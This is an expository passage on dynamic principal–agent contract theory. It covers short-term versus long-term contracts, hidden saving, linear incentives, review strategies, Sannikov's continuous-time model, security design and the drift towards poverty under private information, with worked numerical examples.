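An employer who can see the worker's savings, and can make them a condition of the job, can use the savings in place of the promise. Suppose that each year's contract covers only that year, and that a worker who refuses the second-year job has no other work and lives on savings. A worker with savings of 5.0625 can then get √5.0625 = 2.25 units of utility by refusing, the same amount the long-term contract promised after a success. The second-year employer must offer at least that much utility to hire this worker.

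| First-year result | First-year pay | Amount the worker must save | Second-year wage after success | Second-year wage after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15.625 | 5.0625 | 9 | −2 |
| Failure | 6.625 | 1.5625 | 6 | −1 |

A negative wage means the worker pays the employer out of savings. The worker consumes the same amounts as under the long-term contract in every case, and the expected cost is again 19.125. Nobody has promised anything about the second year, and the second-year employer could be a different firm. But the first-year employer has to control the saving, because a worker who earned 15.625 would otherwise save half of it instead of a third.

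Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, give general conditions under which a sequence of short-term contracts does as well as a long-term one:

- The contract can depend on everything that both sides observe.
- Whenever they sign a new contract, both sides know the same things about the worker's preferences and about the work ahead.
- At every point, making one side better off means making the other worse off. Otherwise a long-term contract might threaten a punishment that hurts both sides, and no later short-term contract would include it.
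- The worker can save and borrow on the same terms as the employer.

The condition on shared knowledge fails if costs are private information or if effort has effects that last into later years. It usually also fails if the worker can save secretly, because the employer no longer knows how much the worker needs the money.

Chiappori, Macho-Stadler and colleagues (1994), in a paper also called *Repeated Moral Hazard*, show that whether short-term contracts can match a long-term one depends on access to credit. If the worker can neither save nor borrow, short-term contracts do worse, because the second-year employer offers every worker the same minimum regardless of what happened in the first year. If the worker can save and the employer can monitor the savings, short-term contracts do as well.

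With hidden saving, renegotiation can undermine even a long-term contract. The contract pays extra for success to deter workers from saving and then slacking. Once the time for saving has passed, both sides would gain by replacing that extra reward with a smaller, less risky one. A worker who expects this will save and slack. Chiappori and colleagues conclude that after the first year the employer can get only the lowest effort from a worker whose saving it can predict.

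*Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation* (Salanie and Rey, 1990) shows that even when the worker has no access to credit, contracts much shorter than the relationship can be enough, provided each one also covers the following year. This year's contract sets next year's pay at a level that delivers everything the employer owes the worker from then on. When next year arrives, the two sides replace the old contract with a new two-year contract worth the same to the worker. Its terms protect the worker in this negotiation, and the employer never has to commit more than a year ahead. *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information* (1996), by the same economists, extends the argument to private information, where renegotiable contracts of this kind can match the best long-term contract that survives renegotiation.

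The worker's freedom to quit limits memory in another way. Chiappori and Macho-Stadler (1990), in *Contrats de travail répétés*, study workers who cannot commit to stay and who gain skill with experience. They find that if workers' outside options are good enough, the best contract has no memory. In the two-year example, suppose a year of experience qualifies the worker for another job worth 2.5. The employer would otherwise promise 2.25 after a success and 1.25 after a failure, but now it must promise 2.5 after both, so all of the first year's reward must come from first-year pay.

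### Pay that depends only on totals

In the contracts described so far, the terms change as results come in. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found a case in which the terms need not change. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their attitude to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth. They choose an effort many times, each effort costs them the equivalent of a sum of money, and the principal pays them once at the end.

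If the agent's utility is −exp(−r × wealth), an extra amount x already earned multiplies the utility of every later outcome by exp(−rx). This doesn't change which gambles the agent prefers, so the principal can offer the same incentive whether the agent has done well or badly so far. Suppose the best one-day contract pays 5 more for a success than for a failure. Then the best contract for 100 days pays a fixed sum plus 5 for each success, regardless of the order in which the successes occur. With more kinds of results, the principal counts each kind and pays a fixed rate for each. If the principal can observe only a total such as profit, the best contract is linear in that total.

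This makes the contract easy to calculate. Suppose total output is effort a plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², effort costs ka²/2, and pay is a fixed sum plus a share b of output. The agent raises effort until the next unit costs b, which gives a = b/k. Bearing the risk costs the agent the equivalent of rb²σ²/2. The share that maximizes the joint surplus is

b = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

With r = 2, k = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the agent keeps half of each extra unit of output. More risk aversion or more noise lowers the share.

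With linear pay, one more success is worth the same every day. If pay instead depended on reaching a single target, an agent who chooses effort daily could watch the running total and would have no reason to keep working once the target was safe or out of reach. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the linear result partly to the agent's freedom to adjust effort, since an agent with so many possible strategies can exploit any complicated rule. A single target can work well when the agent chooses effort once and for all. Mirrlees showed in 1975 that the principal can then pay a flat wage, with a severe penalty for output so low that it almost proves slacking, and get as close as we like to what could be achieved by observing effort.

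The model also avoids the usual problem with hidden saving, because a worker with these preferences is no more inclined to slack with a large bank balance than with a small one. The employer therefore doesn't need to know the balance. This assumption about preferences is more convenient than realistic, since most people worry less about losing a given sum as they become richer.

### What patience achieves

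If the job lasts longer than the example's two years, the employer can spread a reward over more years. With δ = 0.95, an extra 0.1 units of utility every year forever is worth 2 today, which is the gap the worker needs. Putting the whole gap in a single year makes the cost of the risk 0.75, while spreading it this way reduces the discounted total to 0.0375, as long as pay stays well above zero. As δ approaches 1, this cost approaches zero and the employer gets close to the first best, the outcome it could reach by observing effort.

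Economists proved this with simpler schemes before they had the promised-utility method. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, set out to explain why insurers give discounts to clients with few past claims. In their model, the insurer covers all damage, so within a single year the client has no reason to be careful. The insurer charges a low premium if the client's average past claims are no higher than a careful client's expected claims plus a margin of error. Otherwise it charges a premium so high that the client would rather go without insurance.

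The margin has to shrink over time, but not too fast. With no margin, even a careful client would pay the penalty premium again and again forever. If the margin never shrank, clients could be slightly careless every year without paying for it. Rubinstein and Yaari set the margin after t contracts at

√(2λσ² log log t / t), with λ > 1,

where σ² is the variance of a careful client's yearly damage. Suppose a careful client has a 10 percent chance each year of an accident that costs 1. With λ = 1.1, the insurer charges the penalty premium after more than 15 accidents in the first 100 contracts, or more than 1,066 in the first 10,000. A theorem of probability, the law of the iterated logarithm, guarantees that a client who is always careful pays the penalty only a finite number of times. No other way of behaving gives the client a better long-run average.

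This scheme eliminates the inefficiency, but only for people who care solely about their long-run average payoff. An impatient client cares about the early penalties, however few there are. The earlier *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) also left out discounting, and showed that in a long but finite relationship the two sides can keep to an efficient agreement if neither will deviate for a very small gain.

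Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, added discounting and used review strategies. The principal pays a flat wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If the agent has met a quota, a new review begins with a clean record. If not, the two sides use the ordinary one-period contract, which both like less, for M periods before a new review begins.

The quota is the number of successes expected from an agent who always works, less a margin of error. Radner makes the margin grow faster than the square root of the review length R but more slowly than R itself. If an agent succeeds with probability ¾ when working and ¼ when slacking, and the margin is R^(2/3), the quota for a 1,000-day review is 650. An agent who never slacks fails at most 1.9 percent of these reviews, but one who slacks on about 20 percent of the days can still expect to reach the quota. In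 a million-day review, an agent who never slacks fails at most 0.19 percent of the time, and the margin allows slacking on only 2 percent of the days. Long reviews therefore come close to the first best, but they also delay the penalty, so they work only if the agent is patient enough to care about it.

Radner's principal can commit to only one period at a time, so they might be tempted to cut a review short when the agent has already met the quota and is about to ease off. If they do, the agent works only as hard as each period's pay justifies, for long enough to leave the principal worse off. This threat deters the principal, so nobody has to enforce a long-term contract. A principal who could commit to one would do at least as well, so the best long-term contract also approaches the first best as both sides become more patient.

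For any given δ, review strategies are probably not optimal, because they have the weakness of every fixed target. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of output above the quota and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short. *Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes* (1990) replaces the periodic review with a running account. The agent earns a constant wage and keeps the job as long as cumulative losses, measured against a required rate of profit, stay within a fixed limit.

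Patience does not solve every hidden-effort problem. Radner notes that in some partnerships, where several people's efforts are hidden and only their joint output is visible, the loss can remain large however patient the partners are, as long as they discount the future at all. His own result also assumes that luck is independent from one period to the next. His analysis would not generally apply if the agent learned something at the start that affected payoffs throughout the relationship.

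## Promised utility in continuous time

Unless both sides are very patient, the employer can't rely on reviews and has to solve the Bellman equation, usually numerically. In Sannikov's (2008) *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem*, the worker chooses effort and the employer updates the promise at every moment. The Bellman equation then becomes a differential equation in one variable, which is much easier to solve and interpret.

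In this model, output over a short time dt is

dy = a dt + σ dZ,

where a is the worker's effort and σ dZ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ² dt. Over short periods the noise swamps the effort. With a = 0.4 and σ = 1 per year, effort adds about 0.001 to a day's output, while noise typically moves it by 0.05. A single day is almost no evidence of effort, so the employer has to let the evidence build up.

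The worker gets utility u(c) from pay c ≥ 0, with u(0) = 0, and loses utility ψ(a) from effort a. Both sides discount at the same rate, which we now call r.

### How the promise moves

Sannikov measures promised utility w as a constant yearly flow, so a promise of 0.5 is worth as much as 0.5 units of utility a year forever. It moves according to

dw = r[w − u(c) + ψ(a)]dt + rβ(dy − a dt).

The first part is the promise-keeping constraint. The employer has promised the worker utility w, delivers u(c) − ψ(a) now, and carries the shortfall forward with interest. In the second part, dy − a dt is the output surprise, which is actual output minus the output the employer expects if the worker makes the requested effort. The sensitivity β sets how much the promise changes in response to the surprise.

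The worker's expected total utility is the utility already received plus the utility still expected, both discounted to the start. This forecast is a martingale, meaning it has no predictable trend, because any predictable change would already be included. By the martingale representation theorem, a martingale that depends only on this kind of noise moves in proportion to the noise at each instant. The employer therefore needs to choose only the factor of proportion, β, at each instant, rather than a separate promise for every possible output, though β can depend on the whole history.

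The employer can't see effort, so it updates the promise using the effort it asked for. A worker who does slightly less loses rβ of promised utility per unit of effort, on average, and saves rψ′(a). The worker is willing to make the effort a when these are equal:

β = ψ′(a).

With a lower β the worker would slack, and with a higher one the worker would bear more risk than the task requires. The condition also deters large changes in effort, because the worker maximizes βa − ψ(a) and ψ is convex, whereas Spear and Srivastava had to assume that large changes were deterred. Sannikov proves that if the condition holds at every moment, the worker cannot benefit from any plan of deviations over time.

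In Sannikov's main example, u(c) = √c, ψ(a) = 0.4a + 0.5a², r = 0.1 and σ = 1. Suppose that at a promise of 0.5 the contract sets effort at 0.4 and pay at 0.09. The worker gets 0.3 in utility from pay and loses 0.24 to effort, for a net 0.06, which is 0.44 less than the promise. If output is as expected, the promise therefore grows by 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044 a year. The marginal cost of effort is 0.8, so each extra unit of output raises the promise by 0.08, and an extra 0.08 a year forever is worth 0.8 today.

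### When the employer ends the job

Let V(w) be the highest average yearly profit the employer can make if it owes w. It satisfies

V(w) = max { a − c + V′(w)[w − u(c) + ψ(a)] + ½rσ²ψ′(a)²V″(w) },

where the employer chooses effort a > 0 and pay c. The part a − c is current profit, and the term with V′ is the effect of the promise's expected growth on later profit. The last term is the cost of risk. Because V is concave, profit falls on average when the promise is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount.

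The employer can also retire the worker by paying a constant amount and asking for no effort. With square-root utility, a promise of w then costs w² a year. The boundary conditions are

V(0) = 0, V(w̄) = −w̄² and V′(w̄) = −2w̄,

where w̄ is the promise at which the employer retires the worker with pay. To solve the equation, a computer starts at V(0) = 0 and tries different initial slopes. If the slope is too low, the profit curve cuts through the retirement curve −w², and if it is too high, the two never meet. At the right slope they just touch, at w̄.

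The job also ends if the promise falls to zero. A worker who does nothing gets at least zero, and gets more if the contract still offers any chance of pay. The employer can therefore deliver a promise of zero only by stopping pay for good, which leaves it no way to motivate effort.

The employer retires a worker whose promised utility w is high because motivating them costs too much. In the example, a retired worker receives w², and giving them one more unit of utility would cost 2w. The first bit of effort lowers the worker's utility by 0.4 units for each unit of output, and compensating them for this costs 0.8w. Once w passes 1.25, that is more than the output is worth. The employer retires the worker before that point because it must pay for risk as well as effort. It must also be able to commit to paying someone who no longer works.

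Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?*, found gaps in Sannikov's proof and showed that retirement with pay is not guaranteed. It never happens if the first bit of effort is no burden to the worker, a case Sannikov's assumptions exclude, because the employer can then always gain by asking for a little work. It also doesn't happen if effort is so burdensome or output so noisy that no job is profitable. In Sannikov's example, σ would have to be at least 2.5 for output to be that noisy. Possamaï and Touzi's calculations confirm the retirement point in that example, but they also found a case, with the utility function c^(2/3) and different parameters, in which the employer seems never to retire the worker.

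They also correct Sannikov's suggestion that an employer should let a less patient worker rest for a while instead of retiring them for good. The optimal contract keeps the same form when the worker is less patient, and fails to exist only when the employer is much less patient than the worker. Suppose the worker discounts at 10 percent a year, the employer discounts at 25 percent, and utility is the square root of pay. To delay a reward by a year, the employer must raise its utility by 10 percent, which raises its cost by 21 percent. That increase is less than the employer's discount, so the employer can always save by delaying the reward further, and there is no optimal contract.

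### Pay and effort in between

The worker receives no pay when the promise is low. In the example, this probation lasts until the promise reaches the level that maximizes the employer's profit. Below that level, a larger promise raises the employer's profit because it moves the worker away from the low level at which the job ends. Above it, pay rises with the promise, and the inverse Euler equation holds as in discrete time.

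Effort depends on two costs that usually move in opposite directions. A higher promise makes it more expensive to compensate the worker for effort, but it can reduce the cost of exposing the worker to risk, because bad luck is less likely to end the job. Effort therefore does not necessarily rise or fall steadily with the promise. When Sannikov simulated many identical workers under the example's contract, their incomes spread out and average effort fell over time. More of them retired with pay than without, although all of them started with promises nearer the low end of the range.

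As the discount rate r falls towards zero, the loss from hidden effort shrinks roughly in proportion to r. The promise stops drifting, and effort simply falls as the promise rises. Sannikov concludes that the case of very patient workers, the main focus of discrete-time theory, reveals little about how pay and incentives change over a career.

Modeling other careers requires changing only the boundary conditions. If the worker can quit for another job, employment ends when promised utility falls to the value of that job. The employer then pays less early on, to move promised utility away from the quitting point, and relies more on immediate rewards, because the worker may not stay for distant ones. At any given wage, the worker exerts less effort. The employer also delays pay when promotion is possible, but effort is higher because promotion is a cheaper way to reward success later.

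### When a manager can divert cash

DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006), in *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*, apply the method to a manager who is risk-neutral but has too little money to cover losses. Investors fund a project that produces cash at an average rate μ, with noise σ dZ. The manager alone sees the cash and can hide some of it, keeping a share λ of every hidden dollar. The manager discounts at a rate γ, higher than the investors' rate r. If the project ends, the manager gets R elsewhere and the investors get the liquidation value L.

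The promise w is now a sum of money. It grows at the rate γ, falls by whatever the manager receives, and rises or falls by λ for each dollar that reported cash is above or below the expected amount. If it changed by less than λ, the manager would gain by hiding cash. DeMarzo and Sannikov show that the same contract works if the manager can slack instead of steal.

Before any pay is due, the investors' profit satisfies

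rV(w) = μ + γwV′(w) + ½λ²σ²V″(w),

with V(R) = L at the bottom and V′(w̄) = −1 and V″(w̄) = 0 at the top. Here w̄ is the threshold at which pay begins. Below it, adding a dollar to the promise costs the investors less than paying a dollar now, because a larger promise takes the project further from liquidation. They therefore defer all pay. Deferral also has a cost, since the manager is less patient than they are, and at w̄ it stops being worthwhile. From then on, the manager receives whatever would push the promise above w̄.

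Investors liquidate the project when the promise falls to R. A manager who stayed in charge could get more than R by stealing, so liquidation is the only way to deliver a promise that low.

Suppose the project earns 10 a year on average, with σ = 5, and the discount rates are 10 percent for investors and 15 percent for the manager. The manager keeps all hidden cash and has no outside option (λ = 1, R = 0), and liquidation brings in 78. Solving the equation numerically gives a threshold of about 20, where the investors' stake is worth 70. The stake is worth most, about 80, when the promise is near 5. If losses push the promise below that level, both sides would gain by raising it, so the contract depends on the investors' commitment not to raise it.

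Ordinary securities can track the promise. In the example, the firm has a credit line of 20 at 15 percent interest and long-term debt of 70 at 10 percent, and the manager owns the equity. The balance on the credit line always equals 20 minus the promise. If cash is 2 less than expected, the firm borrows an extra 2 and the promise is 2 lower than it would have been. Once the firm has repaid the credit line, it pays any further surplus as dividends. If the firm exceeds the credit limit, it defaults and the investors liquidate it.

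The manager gains nothing by stealing, because a dividend is worth just as much. Draining the credit line and walking away would bring in 20 minus the current balance, which is exactly what staying is worth. The amount of debt matters here. Interest is 7 a year on the debt and 3 on a fully drawn credit line, which together equal the expected cash flow. With more debt the manager would drain the line at once, and with less they would hoard cash rather than pay dividends. In general, the manager holds a share λ of the equity, and the other terms are

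credit limit = (w̄ − R)/λ
debt = (μ − γR/λ − γ × credit limit)/r.

Riskier projects need a longer credit line and can support less debt. In the example, the debt would become negative if the credit limit had to exceed about 67. The firm would then have to keep a cash deposit with its lender while borrowing from it at a higher rate. DeMarzo and Sannikov offer this as an explanation for why many firms do both. Secret saving undermined the best contract for a risk-averse worker, but it does no harm here because money is worth no more to the manager after a bad year than after a good one, and savings earn interest at a rate below γ.

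DeMarzo and Fishman had already found a similar mix of credit, debt and equity in discrete time. Because cash arrives in lumps in their model, investors sometimes have to draw lots to decide whether a firm in default survives. In continuous time the promise can't jump past R, so investors don't need the lottery. Continuous time also makes it possible to work out how the securities change with risk or liquidation value in general, rather than only in particular examples. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues' *Dynamic Security Design* (2006) starts from discrete time and makes the periods shorter and shorter, and Sannikov notes that it arrives at the same contract in the limit. Before the limit, the firm has to shrink when it runs short of cash.

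Clementi and Hopenhayn's discrete-time model also lets the lender decide how much capital to advance each period. The lender keeps the firm below its efficient size until the entrepreneur's promised utility is large enough. The entrepreneur is as patient as the lender, so deferring pay costs nothing, and a successful firm eventually escapes the risk of liquidation. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, the manager is less patient than the investors and so starts taking money out sooner, and a long enough run of losses can always end the firm.

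### Contracts with a deadline

These results assume that news arrives as a steady flow of small surprises, that the agent can change average output but not the amount of noise, and that the relationship has no fixed end. With a deadline, the time left matters as well as the promise, and the employer's equation is much harder to solve. *Backward SDE characterization of the finite horizon Principal-Agent problem* (2026) starts from the general point that Sannikov's method turns the search for a contract into another control problem, which still has to be solved.

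Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon*, solve one such problem. They start from Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear contract, under which a worker with bad results could owe the employer money, and add the rule that pay can't be negative. If the promise falls to zero before the deadline, the worker is certain to receive nothing and stops working.

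The worker's best share of output then changes over time. At each moment it equals Holmstrom and Milgrom's share multiplied by the probability that the worker will still be working at the deadline. In the earlier example that share was a half, so a worker with an 80 percent chance of lasting would keep 0.4 of each extra unit of output. Losses reduce the worker's share, but if the promise holds steady, it rises towards a half as the deadline approaches, because there is less time for a run of losses. Averaged over all workers, including those who have stopped, the share stays constant, since the average of a probability forecast doesn't change over time.

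Economists usually explain stronger incentives late in a contract by the worker's fading concern for reputation or by the temptation to manipulate short-term results. Bovo and colleagues find the same pattern without either. They also find that the employer should start the worker on a positive promise, even if the worker would accept a promise of zero. This "golden hello" guards against the work ending early and is larger for longer contracts.

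## Independent private shocks and the drift towards poverty

Promises about the future can also get people to tell the truth. Suppose a fund insures households against needs that only they can observe, such as an illness or a failed crop. If the fund ran for only one year, it could offer no insurance, because every household would claim a need if doing so brought a larger payment. If the same households come back every year, the fund can pay a household more when it claims a need and less in later years.

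Three studies work out the best contract of this kind when each year's shock is independent of the last. Green's *Lending and the Smoothing of Uninsurable Income* (1987) studies a large population with hidden incomes. Thomas and Worrall's *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information* (1990) studies one borrower and one lender. Atkeson and Lucas's *On Efficient Distribution With Private Information* (1992) studies an economy whose consumers have hidden needs. In all three, people who start equal become increasingly unequal under the best contract, and almost all of them eventually become destitute.

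### Paying for a claim with a lower promise

In Golosov and colleagues' version, a household that consumes c gets utility θU(c), where θ is its need that year. Need is either low, θ_L, or high, θ_H, and averages 1. The fund has full commitment and can borrow and lend at an interest rate that matches δ. Hidden income leads to much the same problem, because a household with a low income has a more urgent use for extra money. Phelan (1993) points out in *Repeated Moral Hazard and One-Sided Commitment* that the two problems are identical with exponential utility.

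Write u for U(c) and C(u) for what it costs the fund to provide it. If the fund owes a household the promised utility w, its lowest expected discounted cost K(w) satisfies

K(w) = min Σ_θ π(θ)[C(u(θ)) + δK(w′(θ))],

subject to promise-keeping,

w = Σ_θ π(θ)[θu(θ) + δw′(θ)],

and to an incentive constraint for every true need θ and every false claim θ̂,

θu(θ) + δw′(θ) ≥ θu(θ̂) + δw′(θ̂).

The fund chooses four numbers for each w: a current utility and a new promise for each of the two claims.

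A fund that could observe needs would give more to the needy and treat everyone alike afterwards. The households tempted to lie are therefore those with low need, and the constraint that binds is theirs:

θ_L u_L + δw′_L = θ_L u_H + δw′_H.

Golosov and colleagues prove that the other constraint is slack and that the new promises lie on either side of the old one, with w′_H < w < w′_L. A household that claims high need gets more now and a lower promise. Households with high need accept this trade because they value current consumption more, while a household with low need is indifferent to it.

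Suppose utility is logarithmic, δ is 0.7 (so a period lasts about seven years at 5 percent interest), and needs of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely. A fund that spent 100 per household on average and could observe needs would pay 150 to households with high need and 50 to the others. When needs are hidden, the best contract pays about 145 and 55. In the next period, households that reported high need get 90 on average, and those that reported low need get 110. A low-need household that lied would gain 0.48 units of utility now and lose 0.48 later. A high-need household gains 1.45 from reporting high need and loses the same 0.48 later.

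With logarithmic utility, the contract keeps the same proportions however much the fund owes. A household whose average has fallen to 90 gets about 130 next time if it claims high need, and its average then falls to 81. If it reports low need, it gets about 50 and its average rises to 99. Each report of low need raises promised utility w by about 0.33 and each claim of high need lowers it by about 0.36, whatever w was before, so w follows a random walk that drifts downwards.

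### Why the drift has no end

The downward drift does not depend on these numbers. Suppose the fund raised both of next year's promises by ε/δ, for some small ε. Both claims would become more attractive by the same amount, so households would have the same reasons to be honest, and each would be better off by ε today. The fund's expected cost would rise by ε times the average of K′(w′). Under the best contract, this must be as cheap as any other way of giving the household ε more, so

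K′(w) = E[K′(w′)].

The marginal cost of the promise is a martingale, a result that corresponds to the inverse Euler equation for pay. Because the fund's cost is convex in the promise, the fund would like to keep the marginal cost constant. It has to vary the promise so that households report their shocks truthfully, but it can avoid predictable changes in the marginal cost.

The rest of the proof, which Golosov and colleagues take from Thomas and Worrall, uses the martingale convergence theorem. A martingale that can't fall below zero converges with probability one, and K′ can't be negative because a larger promise never costs less. If K′ converged to a positive value, the promise would converge too. But the household will repeatedly have a high need, and each time the fund must cut its promise by an amount that does not shrink to zero, or low-need households would lie. So the promise can't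 converge anywhere that leaves room for such cuts. K′ must therefore converge to zero, which corresponds to the lowest possible promise, a result economists call immiseration.

If utility has no lower bound, as with log utility, promised utility falls without bound. If utility is bounded below, the lowest possible promise is the value of consuming nothing forever. A household that reaches this promise stays there, because the fund can deliver it only by paying nothing, whatever the household reports.

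Phelan attributes the drift towards poverty to the way the fund saves money by basing payments on past claims. The fund spreads each reward or punishment over all later years, so every claim changes consumption permanently, and these changes accumulate.

### What the result means for inequality

In the logarithmic example, each period multiplies a household's consumption by about 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. The average of the two is 1, so average consumption across households never changes. But a rise followed by a fall leaves a household with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of what it had. After 1,000 periods, the median household has had 500 of each, so it consumes 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, of its starting level. Only about 5 percent of households consume more than they did at the start, and they account for about 94 percent of total consumption.

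Immiseration therefore describes how a fixed total is divided among households. Each household eventually becomes poor, but at any date some are very rich, and their share of the population shrinks towards zero. The result holds even if the economy can't move resources between periods and must consume the same total each year.

Every household faces the same odds, so this inequality doesn't come from differences in talent or effort. It also doesn't mean that the insurer has exploited anyone. *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment* (Myerson, 2025) shows this with a simplified version of Thomas and Worrall's model, in which a farmer earns 2 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, with equal chance, and only the farmer knows which it was. The banker breaks even, so the farmer gets the best terms that still induce honest reporting.

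With δ = 0.9, the farmer receives 0.965 in a bad year and gives up 0.672 of next year's wealth, which is worth 0.605 today. The difference of 0.36 is a subsidy, which the farmer pays for in good years. The farmer proves that the year really was bad by giving up so much future wealth. Wealth falls by 0.011 a year on average, and each unit of wealth supports 0.1 units of consumption a year, so average consumption falls by about 0.01 every nine years.

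Myerson compares this with a farmer who can always borrow from and save with competing bankers. No banker will then subsidize a bad year, because the farmer could claim to have one every year and invest the subsidy elsewhere. The farmer can still borrow in bad years and save in good ones.

| Arrangement | Steady yearly income the farmer would find equally good | Wealth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
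| No credit or insurance | 0.760 | Constant |
| Competing bankers | 0.975 | Grows without limit |
| Best contract with one banker | 0.990 | Falls without limit |
| Full insurance, if income were observable | 1.000 | Constant |

The long-run outcomes differ because different quantities are martingales. People who manage their own savings keep the expected marginal utility of wealth constant. Marginal utility must converge, and its only possible limit is zero, which means wealth grows without bound. Under the contract, the inverse of marginal utility is the martingale, and it falls to zero, which means ruin. Phelan suggested in 1993 that letting people borrow and save in secret would reduce insurance without changing the long-run outcome, but in Myerson's model outside credit reverses that outcome.

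A farmer at the start would still choose the single banker and sign away the right to deal with any other. Myerson concludes that a society that values having many free and prosperous citizens may have reason to forbid such contracts. The model sets no lower limit on wealth, and Myerson takes the endless fall in wealth to mean that people would eventually rebel, flee, or lose the freedom to do either.

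### A floor under the promise

Phelan observes that at least half the people under these contracts would eventually pay any amount to get out. Courts enforce an insurer's long-term obligations, but they rarely stop a customer from switching to another insurer. Phelan therefore assumes that insurers can commit forever while customers can commit only for the current year.

Insurers compete for customers, so each new contract just breaks even and gives the customer some utility w*. Because a customer can always leave and sign a new contract, no insurer can let the customer's promised utility fall below w*. A new customer who reports a low income receives a payment and starts again at w* the next year. One who reports a high income pays in and is promised more than w*. Insurers can't punish a new customer by lowering the promised utility, but they can still provide insurance because they can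 reward high reports later.

The floor also stops the drift. Bad luck eventually brings a customer back to w*, but good luck can lift them again, so the population settles into a stable spread of rich and poor. Phelan (1995), the published version, includes a numerical example in which long-run consumption is nearly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve, while consumption itself has a longer tail at the top than at the bottom. But trade can disappear if insurers are much more patient than their customers. The insurers would want to pay customers early and collect later, and the customers would leave before it was time to pay.

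Atkeson and Lucas (1993), in *Efficiency and Equality in a Simple Model of Efficient Unemployment Insurance*, impose a floor directly. Each period a worker either finds a job opportunity or doesn't, and nobody else can tell whether a worker without a job turned one down. The floor limits how much future consumption anyone can trade for consumption today. Atkeson and Lucas interpret it as a limit on parents' right to sell what their children would consume. In the steady state, some workers are at the floor. Their consumption falls for a time if they find no work, but finding work raises it lastingly.

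Unlike in the original model, people can leave this floor. The fund cannot reward a truthful report at the natural minimum, where a household consumes nothing forever, but at a higher floor it can still offer a larger promise to someone who reports a job or a low need. A higher floor reduces long-run inequality, but it also weakens insurance and lowers expected welfare at the start. Atkeson and Lucas see this as the basic tradeoff between equality and efficiency in their model, and note that efficiency does not justify the floor itself.

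### Preferences and patience

The proof works only if marginal cost can rise without limit. In *On the Long Run Implications of Repeated Moral Hazard* (1998), Phelan shows that whether almost everyone ends up in misery depends on whether marginal utility stays above some positive number as consumption grows. If it falls to zero, as with logarithmic utility, the consumption needed to give someone one more unit of utility rises without limit as they get richer. A vanishing fraction of very rich people can then keep the average marginal cost constant while everyone else's goes to zero.

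If marginal utility has a positive lower limit, marginal cost has a ceiling. Suppose marginal cost starts at 1, must stay between 0 and 4, and can settle only at one end. A quarter of people must then end at the top to keep the average at 1, so three quarters end in misery rather than almost everyone. *Efficient dynamic allocations in endowment economies with linear utilities and private information* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2020) shows that efficient allocations with immiseration always exist even in the extreme case of linear utility, where people don't mind risk. Phelan also finds essentially the same outcome with a finite number of people as with a continuum.

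Patience slows the drift but does not end it. If δ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 in the logarithmic example, a small change in future consumption is enough to deter lying, so the factors of 1.1 and 0.9 become about 1.014 and 0.986. The median household then still has 90 percent of its starting consumption after 1,000 periods, and its consumption would take about 50,000 periods to fall to 0.007 of the starting level.

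Carrasco, Fuchs and Fukuda (2019), in *From equals to despots*, find the same combination when two people with private information repeatedly make a joint decision and can't pay each other. Collective insurance is a special case of their model. As the two become more patient, the value of the best arrangement approaches what they could achieve without private information. Yet in the long run the decision always follows one person's wishes. In some cases that person rules permanently, and in others control occasionally changes hands. Only the loss from private information vanishes as people become almost perfectly patient, though later work sometimes cites the paper as showing that the drift can vanish too.

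### Finite lives and later generations

If people die at random and the fund takes this into account, the risk of death acts like extra impatience, and the contract for anyone still alive drifts as before. But nobody lives for 1,000 periods, so the drift has little time to build up. With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the median person is only 5 percent below the starting level after ten periods, or about 70 years in the example. If every newborn starts with the same promise, the population has a stable distribution of consumption.

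*Insuring uninsurable income* (Ogaku, 2026) combines random lifetimes with a contract in which consumption doesn't depend on the current period's income, and an income shock changes only the next promise. Promised utility itself is then a martingale, so the average promise no longer falls. This result requires people to be only moderately risk-averse. The absence of immiseration depends on this restriction on the contract, while finite lives matter mainly for whether each generation can pay for itself.

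Death no longer limits the drift towards poverty if children inherit their parents' promised utility. The model's infinitely lived household is then a dynasty in which each parent lives for one period and values the child's utility at δ times their own. Farhi and Werning (2005), in *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation*, point out that the contract leading to immiseration is best only by the first generation's standards, because it counts later generations solely through their ancestors' concern for them. Parents have the strongest incentives when their children bear the full consequences of the parents' claims, but each child would have liked insurance against being born into an unlucky family.

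A planner that also cares about later generations directly is more patient than the parents, with a discount factor δ* > δ. Let P(w) be the planner's value from a dynasty with promise w, after subtracting the cost of what it consumes. We can raise all of the next generation's promises by ε/δ as before. Parents again gain ε, but the planner now weighs the effect on the future by δ* instead of δ, which gives

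E[P′(w′)] = (δ/δ*)P′(w).

On average, the slope P′ moves towards zero each generation. When the planner counted only the first generation, the slope was zero only at the bottom. When the planner also counts later generations, P peaks well above the bottom, because the planner values raising a very poor dynasty's welfare more than the resources it takes. Promises tend to move towards this peak from either side. In one of Farhi and Werning's examples, the discount factor is 0.9 for parents and 0.975 for the planner, so the expected slope shrinks by about 8 percent per generation.

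Farhi and Werning show that any difference in patience is enough to replace endless inequality with a steady state in which nobody is stuck in misery. The optimal policy still rewards and punishes children for what their parents reported, but the effect fades over the generations. In a version where people differ in productivity, the planner can carry out this policy with an income tax and a progressive estate tax, which charges more fortunate parents a higher rate.

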